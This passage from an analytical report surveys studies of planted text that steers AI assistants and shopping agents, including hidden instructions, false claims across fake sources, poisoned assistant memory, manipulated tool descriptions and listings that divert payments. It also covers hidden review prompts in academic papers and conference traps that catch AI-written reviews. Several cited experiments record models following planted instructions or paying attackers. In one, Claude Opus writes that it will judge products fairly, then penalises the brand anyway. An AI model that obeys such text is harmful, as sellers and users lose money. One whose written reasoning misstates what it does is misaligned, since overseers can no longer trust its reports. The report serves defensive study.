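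Server logs showed that nine assistants fetched the page. Only Mistral followed the instruction. Claude, Grok and Kimi pointed out the instruction and warned the user.

The battery claim was much more successful. All eight assistants that answered from the page repeated it. Gemini, Mistral, Qwen and ERNIE presented it as fact, while Claude, Grok, Kimi and DeepSeek said it was anecdotal or unverified. The ninth, Perplexity, said it couldn't retrieve the page but included the claim in its suggested follow-up questions.

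The testers ran Perplexity twice and every other assistant once, so repeating the test might sort the assistants differently. They also deliberately made the instruction obvious. They asked what the page said, so an assistant that reported the battery claim was answering the question. The important difference is whether it told the user how weak the evidence was.

Larger tests have also found wide differences between models. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) describes 5,525 runs by the security company Lasso Security, which published a false claim that colloidal silver can heal coeliac disease. When fake articles endorsed the claim, Llama-4-Maverick promoted it in up to 98 percent of runs and GPT-4o-mini in up to 84 percent, while Grok and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently resisted it.

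A model that resists in one test may fail in another. Grok repeated the false accounts of Xarumei as fact, though it was sceptical about the earbuds and the silver. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted Lasso's medical claim, but in a separate test of 13 models, attackers got it to recommend their product or service in 12.5 percent of cases.

### Which is the greater threat to a seller?

That separate test best compares instructions with false claims. For *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They put attackers' pages among real search results and counted how often each model recommended what the attacker wanted.

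| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction hidden from human readers | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| A false claim hidden in the same way | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0% |
| One page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% | 0% |
| Several pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% | 0% |
| A false authority and pages that cite it | 37.2% | 65.9% | 0% |

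The first two rows are the fairest comparison because only the wording differs. On Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction worked in one case out of 44 and the false claim in eight. But neither worked on eight of the 13 models, so wording alone explains little of the overall pattern. False claims worked much more often on pages that looked like ordinary evidence, sometimes several at once. Chen and colleagues did not test an instruction on such pages.

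Their explanation is that developers have trained models to recognise and refuse instructions in outside material, whereas these attacks supply false evidence and let the model draw its own conclusion. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in kettle reviews without knowing about kettles, but a false report of a leak looks exactly like a true one. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues found a similar gap between explicit instructions and false statements when they tested a defence on agents.

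Planted instructions are arguably more dangerous than planted lies. An instruction can make an AI system drop a seller without giving a reason, as Bing did with the *Nachmittag Post*, whereas a lie normally has to appear in the answer, where the target can find it and object. Instructions also still work on some systems, and the shopping agents that Wang, Li and colleagues tested often followed them.

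False claims are probably a greater threat to most sellers than planted instructions. They get past defences that stop instructions, and whoever publishes them can pass them off as honest opinions or mistakes, as people who post fake negative reviews of competitors have long done. A planted instruction is hard to explain away once someone finds it, and it may backfire because some models avoid a brand whose page contains planted text.

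Firms that sell manipulation of AI answers also seem to favour false claims. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that some firms offer "competitor-smearing" services, which feed AI systems false information to make rival brands less visible. It described AI answers being manipulated by publishing large numbers of misleading articles through many accounts, but did not mention planted instructions. CGTN named no company that had lost business as a result. According to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), vendors who influence the answers AI systems give investors about listed companies also plant damaging information about competitors.

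Chen and colleagues measured whether a model would recommend the attacker's choice, but nobody has run an equally careful comparison for disparagement. Lies may work even better for disparagement, because an attacker who wants to hurt a competitor doesn't need the model to recommend a particular product. A shopper with several good kettles to choose from may rule one out at the first mention of a fault.

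In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made leading models disparage individuals and give skewed product advice by subtly altering images, without using instructions or false text.

### Can't the system check other sources?

Because an AI search product reads many pages, accurate pages can sometimes outweigh a lie planted on one. ChatGPT treated the stories about Fred Brazeal as doubtful because no reliable source had confirmed them. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* reports that planted pages produced the attacker's answer for about 80 percent of queries in controlled tests, but that the share fell to nearly one in four when the collection also held over 100,000 clean documents. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that four AI search tools soon cited an invented concept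 that researchers had posted about, while the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

When a concept is invented, there are no other sources to check a claim against. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 claims that no existing page covered, published one page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them in three tones. The planted page appeared in 31 percent of the 504 answers. Of the answers that used its content, 73.2 percent gave no warning, so about one in five of all answers used the planted content without a warning.

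Asking a sceptical question did little to keep the page out of the answer. The page appeared in 28 percent of answers to sceptical questions and 31 percent of answers to neutral ones. Among the answers that used the page, 41 percent included a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16 percent when it was neutral, but most still had none. The page appeared least often when the question presupposed a conspiracy, possibly because such questions make the models more cautious.

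Extensive coverage doesn't necessarily protect a well-known company from a planted lie, because the lie usually concerns something specific, such as a fault in this year's model. There may be thousands of pages about a kettle but none that says its handle doesn't melt, since honest sellers don't publish denials of accusations that nobody has made yet.

The attacker can also supply the other sources himself. On Gemini 3 Flash, Chen and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose from 39 percent with one false page to 77 percent with three apparently independent ones, whereas repeating the same source made almost no difference. The model in effect checked for agreement but didn't detect that one person had written all three pages. Instructing models to examine their sources and cross-check claims was only partly effective, reducing the overall success rate from 31 to 25 percent on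 Gemini 3 Flash and from 17 to 6 percent on MiniMax-M2.7.

Stricter checking would also hurt some honest sellers, because a new company can lose customers when a model wrongly doubts its products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that never recommended the attacker's choice in the main test. Chen and colleagues then asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw, a genuine AI agent program, with no false pages among the results. In eight of ten cases, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe.

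## Making a rival look like the one who cheated

Some AI models avoid a product when they find text planted in its favour. This discourages sellers from planting such text, but a model usually can't tell who wrote it, so an honest seller may lose sales because of text someone else planted. Framing a rival this way works only if whoever finds the planted praise penalises the rival for it instead of ignoring it. Marketplaces had the same problem when they suspended sellers for fake praise that those sellers' rivals had bought.

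People penalise planted text too. Some employers reject applicants over it, and scientific conferences reject papers. The danger to an innocent person depends largely on what proof the employer or conference requires that he wrote the text.

### One document out of four

Paeng gave AI models 40 Korean documents about wireless earbuds and asked for the two best products. The target was a pair made by Edifier, a little-known brand that two of the models never recommended in 100 attempts each without documents. Four of the 40 documents were about these earbuds. Paeng planted an instruction in one of the four, a blog review, telling the models to recommend the earbuds. In another version, Paeng also lengthened the review and filled it with exaggerated praise. The experiments covered seven models and more than 4,500 trials. The table shows how often three of the models put the earbuds in their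 top two.

| Documents about the brand | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four unaltered | 54% | 26% | 17% |
| Three unaltered, one with a planted instruction | 8% | 8% | 40% |
| Three unaltered, one manipulated in every way tested | 0% | 2% | 67% |
| Three unaltered, the fourth removed | 28% | 8% | not tested |

The instruction made GPT-4o-mini recommend the earbuds more often, and it had the same effect on three newer GPT models in similar tests. The two larger Claude models recommended the earbuds less often. The rate for the smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5, hardly changed, going from 14 to 12 percent.

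Claude may have recommended Edifier's earbuds less often simply because it spotted the instruction and discarded the whole document, which left only three documents about them. To test this, Paeng replaced the document with a review of another company's earbuds, and Opus recommended Edifier 28 percent of the time. If Opus had merely discarded the manipulated document, the rate should have stayed near 28 percent, but it fell to zero when Paeng used every manipulation. It fell to 8 percent with the instruction alone, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Opus apparently penalized the brand for the planted text, even though three honest documents still supported it.

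Sonnet's results are consistent with a simpler explanation, that it ignored the planted instruction. It recommended Edifier in 8 percent of trials both with the instruction and with the document removed. Under full manipulation the rate was 2 percent, but that is one recommendation in 50 trials instead of four, too small a difference to show an effect. Paeng presents both models as examples of the effect, but only the results for Opus establish it.

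Any estimate of what a rival could achieve should start from the three honest documents, because a rival would normally add a page about the brand, not alter one that already helps it. Adding a page with a planted instruction would take Edifier from 28 to 8 percent on Opus but would not lower it on Sonnet. On GPT-4o-mini, the page would probably win Edifier more recommendations, so a rival who didn't know which assistant the brand's customers used might end up helping the brand.

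Edifier would have trouble discovering the cause. Opus never refused to answer or gave a warning in these trials. It recommended other brands instead, mostly Apple, Samsung and Sony. Paeng also had Opus check each document for planted text and write out its reasoning before choosing. Opus identified the instruction in every trial, and in 96 percent of them it wrote that it would ignore the instruction and judge the earbuds on their merits. Anyone investigating a complaint from Edifier would find this written assurance of fair treatment. But Opus then recommended the earbuds in 4 percent of trials, compared with 72 percent when it reasoned in writing about documents with no planted text.

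Warning Opus about planted text helped only a little. Telling it to judge by specifications such as battery life and price worked better, but raised the rate only to 36 percent.

The penalty seems to fall on the brand the text favours. When Paeng manipulated a document about Apple's earbuds instead, Opus recommended them 42 percent of the time, down from 76, while Edifier's rate changed no more than chance would explain. Samsung's rate fell from 34 to 20 percent in the same kind of test, which could also be chance.

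Paeng worked alone and tested one product in one language, with 50 trials behind each figure for Opus and Sonnet. Paeng gave the documents directly to the models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a live system's search would lead it to read the planted page. Newer Claude models have since replaced the ones tested. It is also unclear why Opus behaved this way. Paeng acknowledges that a crude association between the brand's name and the suspicious text would explain the results as well as a judgement about the brand would. Paeng did not observe an attack on a competitor, though one remains possible.

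### Papers that instruct their reviewers

Scientific conferences have punished planted text more openly than anyone else. They choose papers by peer review, in which other researchers assess each submission, and some reviewers now have a chatbot do this for them. In *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity*, Price (2025) relayed a report by the newspaper Nikkei that 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries contained hidden instructions meant to secure good reviews. Most were in computer science, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some researchers are hiding secret messages in their papers*. They were preprints, versions that authors post online themselves, often while a conference is still considering the paper.

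Instructions like these can work very well on a reviewer who relies on AI. Search Engine Journal describes a July 2026 study in which Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin ran 100 real papers through ChatGPT and Gemini. Planted text steered the review in the paper's favour more than 98 percent of the time with both models. A conference that overlooked such text would give an advantage to anyone willing to use it.

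In July 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had to decide what to do about hidden prompts after it had already chosen its papers. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden prompt scientific misconduct if it is meant to get a favourable review. Reviewers were not allowed to write reviews with AI, but the organisers rejected that as an excuse. They compared the prompt to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. They found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. With the conference about a week away, they judged rejection too severe and reported the authors to the conference's board instead.

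The rules for 2026 are much harsher. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every paper by an author of the offending one, "regardless whether all authors knew about it". In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, who chaired that year's programme, warned the heads of research groups that this applied to them. If a professor is an author on six submissions and a student plants text in one, the conference could reject all six. Co-authors on the other five, who may never have met the student, would then lose a paper too.

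The offence still requires that someone intended to manipulate an AI system, but the organisers don't have to show who that was before penalising the others.

A co-author may plausibly not know that their paper contains a hidden prompt. For *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, the computer scientist Nil Mamano interviewed an anonymous author whose paper a major conference had rejected over a hidden prompt. The author had got the idea from a social media post and added the prompt without consulting the co-authors, who didn't object when they found out later. The conference's policy hadn't explicitly forbidden hidden prompts at the time, and the author compared the prompt to putting hot sauce in one's lunch to catch a colleague who steals it.

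The wording of the prompts weakens that defence. Search Engine Journal reports that the researcher Zhicheng Lin, who examined 18 such manuscripts, dismissed similar claims because the text consistently asked for praise, whereas a genuine trap would ask the AI system to refuse the job or reveal itself. The wording is good evidence of what the writer wanted, but it doesn't show which author wrote it. Applying Lin's argument outside peer review would be dangerous, since anyone framing a rival would also write text that appeared to serve the rival's interests.

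### What counts as proof

A conference can usually be confident that text planted in a submitted paper came from one of its authors, because they prepare and upload the file themselves. An outsider would need access to their account or draft. A web page about a pair of earbuds is different because anyone can publish one.

Establishing which author was responsible is harder. The preprint repository arXiv keeps every version of a paper, and often the files used to produce it, which can show when the text was added and removed. The Star's *'Give a positive review'* (2025) used these records to find a prompt in the second version of a paper from the National University of Singapore that was missing from the third. The paper had six authors, including an assistant professor and several doctoral students. The university said the paper had been withdrawn from peer review and that the university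 would deal with the matter under its misconduct policies. A version history can't show which of the six typed the prompt, so a fair inquiry would also need drafts, messages or a confession.

In the clearest case so far, the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics paper containing a hidden prompt, as Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) reported in November 2026. The authors settled the case by confirming that they had inserted the prompt in a revised version of the manuscript, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher investigated first and retracted the paper for breaching editorial policies.

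Retraction Watch also describes a less conclusive case, found by the research-integrity sleuth Nick Brown. He discovered text hidden in a figure in a preprint and saw no reasonable way to interpret it except as an instruction to AI reviewers. The preprint shows that somebody wrote the instruction, but the journal's version of the paper doesn't contain it, so it's unclear whether any reviewer received it.

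A Connecticut court did the most to hear the accused before imposing a penalty. Search Engine Journal reports that Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit, filed a motion in July 2026 containing hidden instructions for any AI system to agree with him. The judge issued a written warning, ordered him to explain himself and set a hearing. Elliott put more hidden text in a filing on the morning of the hearing, and the judge sanctioned him two days later. He told the news site 404 Media that he had been checking whether the court used AI. There was little doubt that Elliott was responsible, because the text was in his own filings, he did it again after a warning, and he explained why he had done it.

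Employers have much less evidence and don't have to hold a hearing. In the same month, the Stanford researcher Ya'el Courtney found hidden instructions in several applications for a job as a laboratory technician. A recruiter who rejects such an applicant normally relies on the résumé alone. A rival can seldom edit someone else's résumé, so deliberate framing is unlikely here. But an applicant who didn't know his template contained hidden text is just as innocent as one who was framed, and he seldom learns why he was rejected.

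### When the organisers plant the text

Conferences also plant text themselves, to catch reviewers who use AI against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML did this in 2026. Reviewers worked under one of two policies, and those under the stricter one had agreed not to use AI at all. The organisers added hidden instructions to each submission for an AI system to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

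The organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people under the stricter policy. A person then checked each case, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text. The organisers deleted the reviews. Authors had nominated a reviewer in return for having their own paper assessed, and the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because the nominated reviewer had broken the rule.

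This is far better proof than finding a prompt in a paper, because the organisers wrote the text, knew which file contained it and could match a review to that file. A reviewer is very unlikely to have produced both phrases by accident. But the penalty again affected people who had done nothing wrong, because the reviewer's co-authors lost their paper too.

The practice can have the side effect of making innocent authors look as if they cheated, which is close to framing them. NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, also planted hidden text in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed the text in the first paper he was reviewing and rejected it because he thought the authors had put the text there. He reversed his decision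 after he found hidden text in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing it online.

The first paper escaped a penalty because Auer had other papers to compare it with. He suspects that other reviewers have made the same mistake and not corrected it, though he has no figures. The organisers say they have told every reviewer who noticed the text not to penalise individual papers, but that doesn't help if a reviewer marks a paper down without saying why. The organisers could settle a case like this by comparing the reviewer's copy with the file the authors uploaded. The reviewer can't make that comparison.

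### Too lenient or too harsh

If the only response to planted text is to ignore the instruction, a cheat loses nothing by trying. He gains when the text goes unnoticed and ends up where he started when it doesn't. A penalty changes that calculation, but how large it has to be depends on how often readers find the text. Suppose they find it with probability *d*, a successful attempt is worth *G* to the cheat, and a penalty costs him *P*. Cheating stops being worthwhile on average when

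*P* > *G* × (1 − *d*)/*d*

To deter planted text, the penalty must outweigh the gain from a success if readers find half of all cases, and outweigh nine times that gain if they find only one in ten. ICML's rule of rejecting all of an author's papers makes sense on this reasoning, since many reviewers will never look for hidden text.

An innocent person who is framed suffers the same penalty as a cheat. Someone framing a rival, unlike a cheat, wants the text to be found, so a penalty set high to make up for poor detection does its full damage to the rival. Better detection eases the conflict between deterring cheats and protecting people who are framed, because it allows lighter penalties. When readers find nine cases in ten, a penalty worth a little over a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating.

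If a marketplace has to prove who planted praise on a blog before it acts, it protects innocent sellers but lets many guilty ones go unpunished. An accused seller can always blame a competitor, and sometimes he will be right. Sellers who manipulate through anonymous accounts have little reason to fear punishment, because their authorship is hard to prove.

The strength of the presumption of guilt should therefore depend on who could have written the text. For a conference paper, it is reasonable to presume that one of the authors wrote it and to let them show otherwise. It is harder to justify extending the penalty to unrelated papers by people who may not have known about the text. A résumé justifies a weaker presumption because the text may have come from a template, and an employer can test the presumption by asking the applicant. Praise for a kettle in a stranger's blog post is hardly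 evidence against the kettle's maker.

An AI shopping assistant mostly deals with pages of that last kind. It has to answer in seconds, and it can't question the maker or look up who registered the blog. If it discards the suspect page without penalising the product, a maker who planted the text on his own page still loses the benefit of that page, while a maker whom a rival tried to frame loses nothing because his honest pages still count.

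## Agents steered away from the right seller or service

A shopping agent can choose the shop, call the services it needs and send the money itself, whereas a shopper who only gets advice from an assistant may still compare sellers before buying. If planted text steers the agent, the seller it would otherwise have chosen loses the order. This can happen at several points in a purchase, and who bears the loss depends on where it happens.

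| What goes wrong | What the user loses | What the bypassed seller loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends or buys the wrong product | Often little, unless the product is worse or costs more | The sale |
| The agent calls the wrong tool or service | Often nothing, unless the tool is malicious | The use of its tool and any fee |
| The agent pays the wrong account | The money | The order, or its payment if it has already delivered |

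### What a wrong purchase costs each side

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, provide a simple way to measure the user's loss. Working mostly at Microsoft, they built a simulated market in which AI agents acting for customers deal with AI agents acting for businesses. They define a customer's benefit from a purchase as

*V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer to have her need met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets all her requirements and 0 if it doesn't.

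Suppose a suitable kettle is worth $80 to a shopper and the best one costs $40, but planted text makes her agent buy a competitor's for $42. If that kettle also meets her needs, she is $2 worse off, while the first kettle's maker loses a $40 sale. If it doesn't meet her needs, she loses $42 instead of gaining $40 and has good reason to complain. Diversions are therefore least likely to be discovered when the bypassed seller bears nearly all of the loss.

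### Manipulation in a market of agents

In the manipulation tests by Bansal and colleagues, customers' agents looked for Mexican restaurants or contractors. The researchers compared honest business descriptions with five kinds of manipulation: fake credentials, invented popularity, frightening claims about competitors, a planted instruction promoting the business, and a planted instruction that used false accusations to warn agents away from competitors.

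Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the instruction with false accusations had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. When exposed to planted instructions, GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the manipulating business, leaving its honest competitors with nothing. Fake credentials and false claims of popularity also easily swayed the two small models.

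Sellers in this market could also lose orders without any manipulation. Every model accepted the first offer it received in 60 to 100 percent of cases, and the third offer seldom succeeded. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some tests. A seller whose orders fall therefore can't conclude from sales alone that someone has steered customers' agents away, because the seller may have answered too slowly.

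Developers have since replaced most of these models, and there seems to be no direct follow-up that repeats the manipulation tests on newer ones.

### When the user has the last word

Many assistants recommend a product but leave the decision to the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, tested whether leaving the decision to the user protects the other sellers. The assistant ran on GPT-5, and six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played the users. The tasks covered shopping, travel, software and organisational decisions, with three options in each. The researchers ran them in three existing test environments for proactive assistants, which make suggestions without being asked.

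The provider of one option could write only the text about its own product and knew nothing about the user. Averaged over the six simulated users, planted text raised users' approval rate for that product from 10 to 87 percent in the PARE environment, from 16 to 63 percent in TGL, and from 27 to 61 percent in ProPerSim.

The researchers also report what happened to the alternatives when GPT-5 played both the assistant and the user. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

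| Environment | Approved the promoted product | Approved an alternative | Approved nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | 12% → 88% | 24% → 1% | 64% → 10% |
| TGL | 24% → 57% | 23% → 1% | 54% → 42% |
| ProPerSim | 27% → 56% | 26% → 13% | 47% → 31% |

The alternatives lost nearly all their approvals in two environments and about half in the third. But their losses accounted for only 30 to 67 percent of the promoted product's gain. The rest came from cases that would otherwise have ended without an approval. The planted text therefore harmed competitors and also led users to accept things they would probably have turned down.

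The planted text contained an instruction to argue for one of the products, but didn't change any facts about them. The assistant used the user's notes and preferences to make the argument. A user would find it hard to tell such a recommendation from good personal advice.

These results are limited because real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, and because the promoted product always met the user's core requirements. Approval rates were lower when the product was worse than the alternatives on quality and cost. In a separate test with longer conversations, six out of 25 users gave full approval with the planted text, compared with two out of 25 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

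### The nearest competitor is most at risk

The kettle example suggested that diversion is hardest to notice when the substitute suits the user, and it also seems to work best in those cases. Wang, Li and colleagues tried to make their shopping agents buy a particular product. They succeeded in 71 to 79 percent of runs when the product belonged to the category the user wanted, and in 28 to 31 percent when it belonged to another. Attacks promoting a product from the same category disrupted the user's task in only 8 to 13 percent of runs. A planted review for one kettle is therefore much more dangerous to other kettle makers than to sellers of other products.

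A seller can also lose an order after it has been placed. The same researchers planted negative reviews to make agents cancel orders, and succeeded in up to 56 percent of runs with GPT-5 and 86 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Product images can also steer an agent. In a small test with three pack sizes of Diet Pepsi, Wang, Li and colleagues altered only the picture of the least popular pack. The share of agents' choices going to that pack rose from 10 to 77 percent, while the previous favourite's share fell from 70 to 20 percent.

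### Calling another company's tool

Agents also choose among tools for jobs such as forecasting the weather or checking an email address. They decide mainly from each provider's description of its own tool, as with the news plugins in the 2024 experiment.

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on real tools. They took ten tasks with five comparable tools each and gave the agents 100 requests per task. Without manipulation, the agents chose a given tool for about 20 percent of requests on average. The researchers then used a language model to rewrite one tool's name and description without changing what the tool did. Its average share rose to 82 percent on a DeepSeek model, 74 percent on GPT-OSS-20B and 34 percent on Llama 3.1. A provider could expect slightly lower shares, because the researchers kept each tool's best result from several rounds of rewriting.

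If one tool takes 82 percent of the requests, the other four share at most 18 percent, so their average share falls from about 20 percent to less than 5. The user may lose nothing, since any of the five would have worked.

A fixed sentence added to each description worked better than the tailored rewriting on five of the six models. On Grok 3 Mini, the tool with the added sentence received 90 percent of requests. Plain praise had no such effect in the 2024 plugin experiment. One likely reason is that the added sentence also included unsupported endorsements and urged agents to use the tool.

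The user is also at risk if the tool itself is malicious. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) considers an attacker who gives such a tool an ordinary-looking description that makes the agent choose it over harmless ones. The attacker needs no access to the agent or to users' requests.

### Paying the wrong account

An agent can choose the right seller and still send the money to someone else. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that looks for a payment service while booking a trip and finds a listing with instructions to send the payment to the attacker's account. Louck tested planted text in marketplace listings on eight models, most of them older, in 1,440 trials. The compliance rate was 99 to 100 percent for GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral, 68 percent for GPT-4o, 10 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, and zero for two Claude models and Gemini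 Pro.

Louck considers flaws in the platforms more serious. On one of the three platforms examined, an attacker could change the account that received a payment, regardless of which model the agent used. The seller loses the payment even though this isn't prompt injection.

A misdirected payment is easier to discover than a steered recommendation, because the seller has an order but hasn't been paid. If the seller withholds the goods, the user bears the loss and the seller may lose the order. If the seller has already delivered them, the seller may bear the loss or dispute it with the user.

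Payment systems can make such theft harder without preventing an agent from being steered to a different seller earlier in the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed records to show what the user authorised. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes how text in a merchant's product description can influence which product the agent ranks first while those records are being prepared. The signatures remain valid and the payment matches the records, but the money goes to a seller the agent would not otherwise have chosen.

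Criminals have already built web pages to get payments from agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a fraudulent website disguised as software documentation that contained instructions for agents to buy a $3 licence. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. The company then tested 26 models in an agent with a simulated payment method and no spending limit. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

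It is unclear whether any real agent has paid. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. The site also accepted cards, so an agent could have paid without the payment appearing in the wallet. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspects that the attacker kept the sums small to avoid attention.

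The licence scam harms the user but doesn't take business from anyone, because no real seller offered that licence. Zscaler also found a second site, which impersonated DeBank, a real service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained planted text instructing AI systems to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models Zscaler tested accepted the fake when they were also given the real DeBank site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page.

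### Assistants that remember a company

When an agent is steered to another seller, the bypassed seller normally loses one order. If the planted text gets into an assistant's memory, the seller could lose many more. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were meant to make assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor, and free software made the method easy to adopt.

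The links offered to summarise a page, but clicking one sent the assistant both a request for the summary and the request to remember the company. This is an unusual form of indirect prompt injection because the text reaches the assistant as the user's own message. It still fits the definition because the user knowingly asked only for a summary. Training a model to rank users above outside material does little to help here, since the outside material is labelled as coming from the user.

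If a company's web page gets an assistant with a memory to save a request to recommend its software, the assistant reads that note again in later conversations, where it looks like one of the user's own preferences. When the user asks weeks later which invoicing software to buy, the note can still influence the answer. Removing the page from the web would make no difference, because the note stays in memory until somebody deletes it. A competing software company could lose this sale and others like it, and with the page gone, it would find nothing online to explain why.

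Microsoft showed that companies are attempting this, but not that it works. It didn't report how many people clicked the links, how often assistants saved the request, whether later recommendations changed, or whether any competitor lost a sale. It said that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot. Most of the examples it published were attempts to make assistants treat a company as a trusted source of information, so competitors might at first lose readers rather than customers.

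### A true statement that misleads

Much of the planted text so far gave the agent an instruction or told it something false. Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, showed that a seller can steer agents with a product listing that does neither. They added one true statement that meant little by itself, but false material elsewhere on the web made it look like an important reassurance about safety. An agent that looked up the statement could then conclude that competing products without it were riskier.

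Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI ranked seven listings, one of which had been altered to include a statement. With the statement alone, the altered listing came in the top two an average of 39 percent of the time for beauty products, 40 percent for job postings, 41 percent for holiday rentals and 23 percent for supplements. When the models also received the false material as a search result, these averages rose to 56, 50, 46 and 35 percent. The rise for rentals is small enough to be chance.

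The results behind the averages varied widely. The attack worked on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for most kinds of listing. It generally failed on GPT 5.4, which sometimes ranked the altered listing lower than before. The researchers supplied the search results, so they didn't show that a live search would find the false pages, but they found that Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro often tried to look up the statement.

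Most models could recognise the false material when asked directly whether it was genuine, but they rarely pointed it out while ranking. Opus 4.8 identified the manipulation in at most 10 percent of cases where the material came from a search. In one case, it called the material fabricated but still moved the listing up. Telling models to distrust anything unfamiliar would be a poor remedy, because they could barely distinguish invented terms from real ones that had appeared after their training. They scored between 0.56 and 0.71 on this, where guessing scores 0.5.

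### When does advertising become diversion?

Suppose a kettle maker writes a page for AI agents. Every fact on it is true, the kettle's best points come first, and the layout is easy for a machine to read. An agent chooses this kettle over one with a vaguer description, and the other maker loses an order. That maker has no legitimate complaint, because the agent relied on facts the shopper would want it to consider, and he is free to publish his own.

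A description can be true and still be unacceptable. In the experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues, the product facts were accurate, but the provider also told the assistant how to argue and how to use the user's private information, which was not the provider's decision to make. In the attack by Davidson and colleagues, the statement in the listing was true, but it was persuasive only because of falsehoods published elsewhere.

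A seller acts wrongfully when he knowingly uses a description written for agents to win an order by means other than true information relevant to the user's request. Instructing the agent to rank his kettle first is wrongful even if the kettle is the best, although then no competitor loses anything. Asking the agent to remember his company is also wrongful, because the user asked for a summary, not a lasting preference.

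Persuasive wording is harder to judge. When Sneh and colleagues paraphrased tool descriptions as a defence, agents spread their choices more evenly among similar tools, which suggests that much of their earlier preference came from the wording. One could test any product description by rewriting it neutrally, with all the relevant facts intact, and checking whether the agent still chooses the product.

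Failing that test wouldn't prove wrongdoing, since advertisements aimed at people also depend on wording, and companies routinely test which version sells best. Davidson and colleagues distinguish content that a reader can assess and reject from content that exploits how the reader processes information, but they acknowledge that the boundary isn't always clear.

Sellers should arguably be held to a higher standard when they write for agents. A shopper uses an agent partly to compare products by her criteria, and she may never see the wording that influenced it. If a seller knows that his wording makes agents disregard those criteria, he is diverting trade. But if he has only written an attractive description and an agent gives it too much weight, the problem is mainly a flaw in the agent, which its developer should correct.

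Davidson and colleagues used an AI model to review the listing rules of 15 online platforms for products, jobs and holiday rentals. Two of the researchers spot-checked the results. All 15 platforms required sellers to describe their own offerings truthfully, eight prohibited manipulation of search rankings, and three prohibited unfair claims about competitors. None prohibited content designed to steer the AI agents that read it. The researchers recommend that platforms prohibit such content. They concede that platforms couldn't check every listing, but argue that a rule would at least make clear that the seller is at fault.

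## How much planted text has been found, and at whom it is aimed

Experiments show what planted text can do, but not how often people plant it or why. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), the largest count on the open web so far, found instructions to AI systems on about one page in 124,000. Most of this text is meant to disrupt AI systems, keep them away or expose them. About a tenth is meant to improve somebody's reputation, and the researchers list no category for attacks on a named competitor.

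### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

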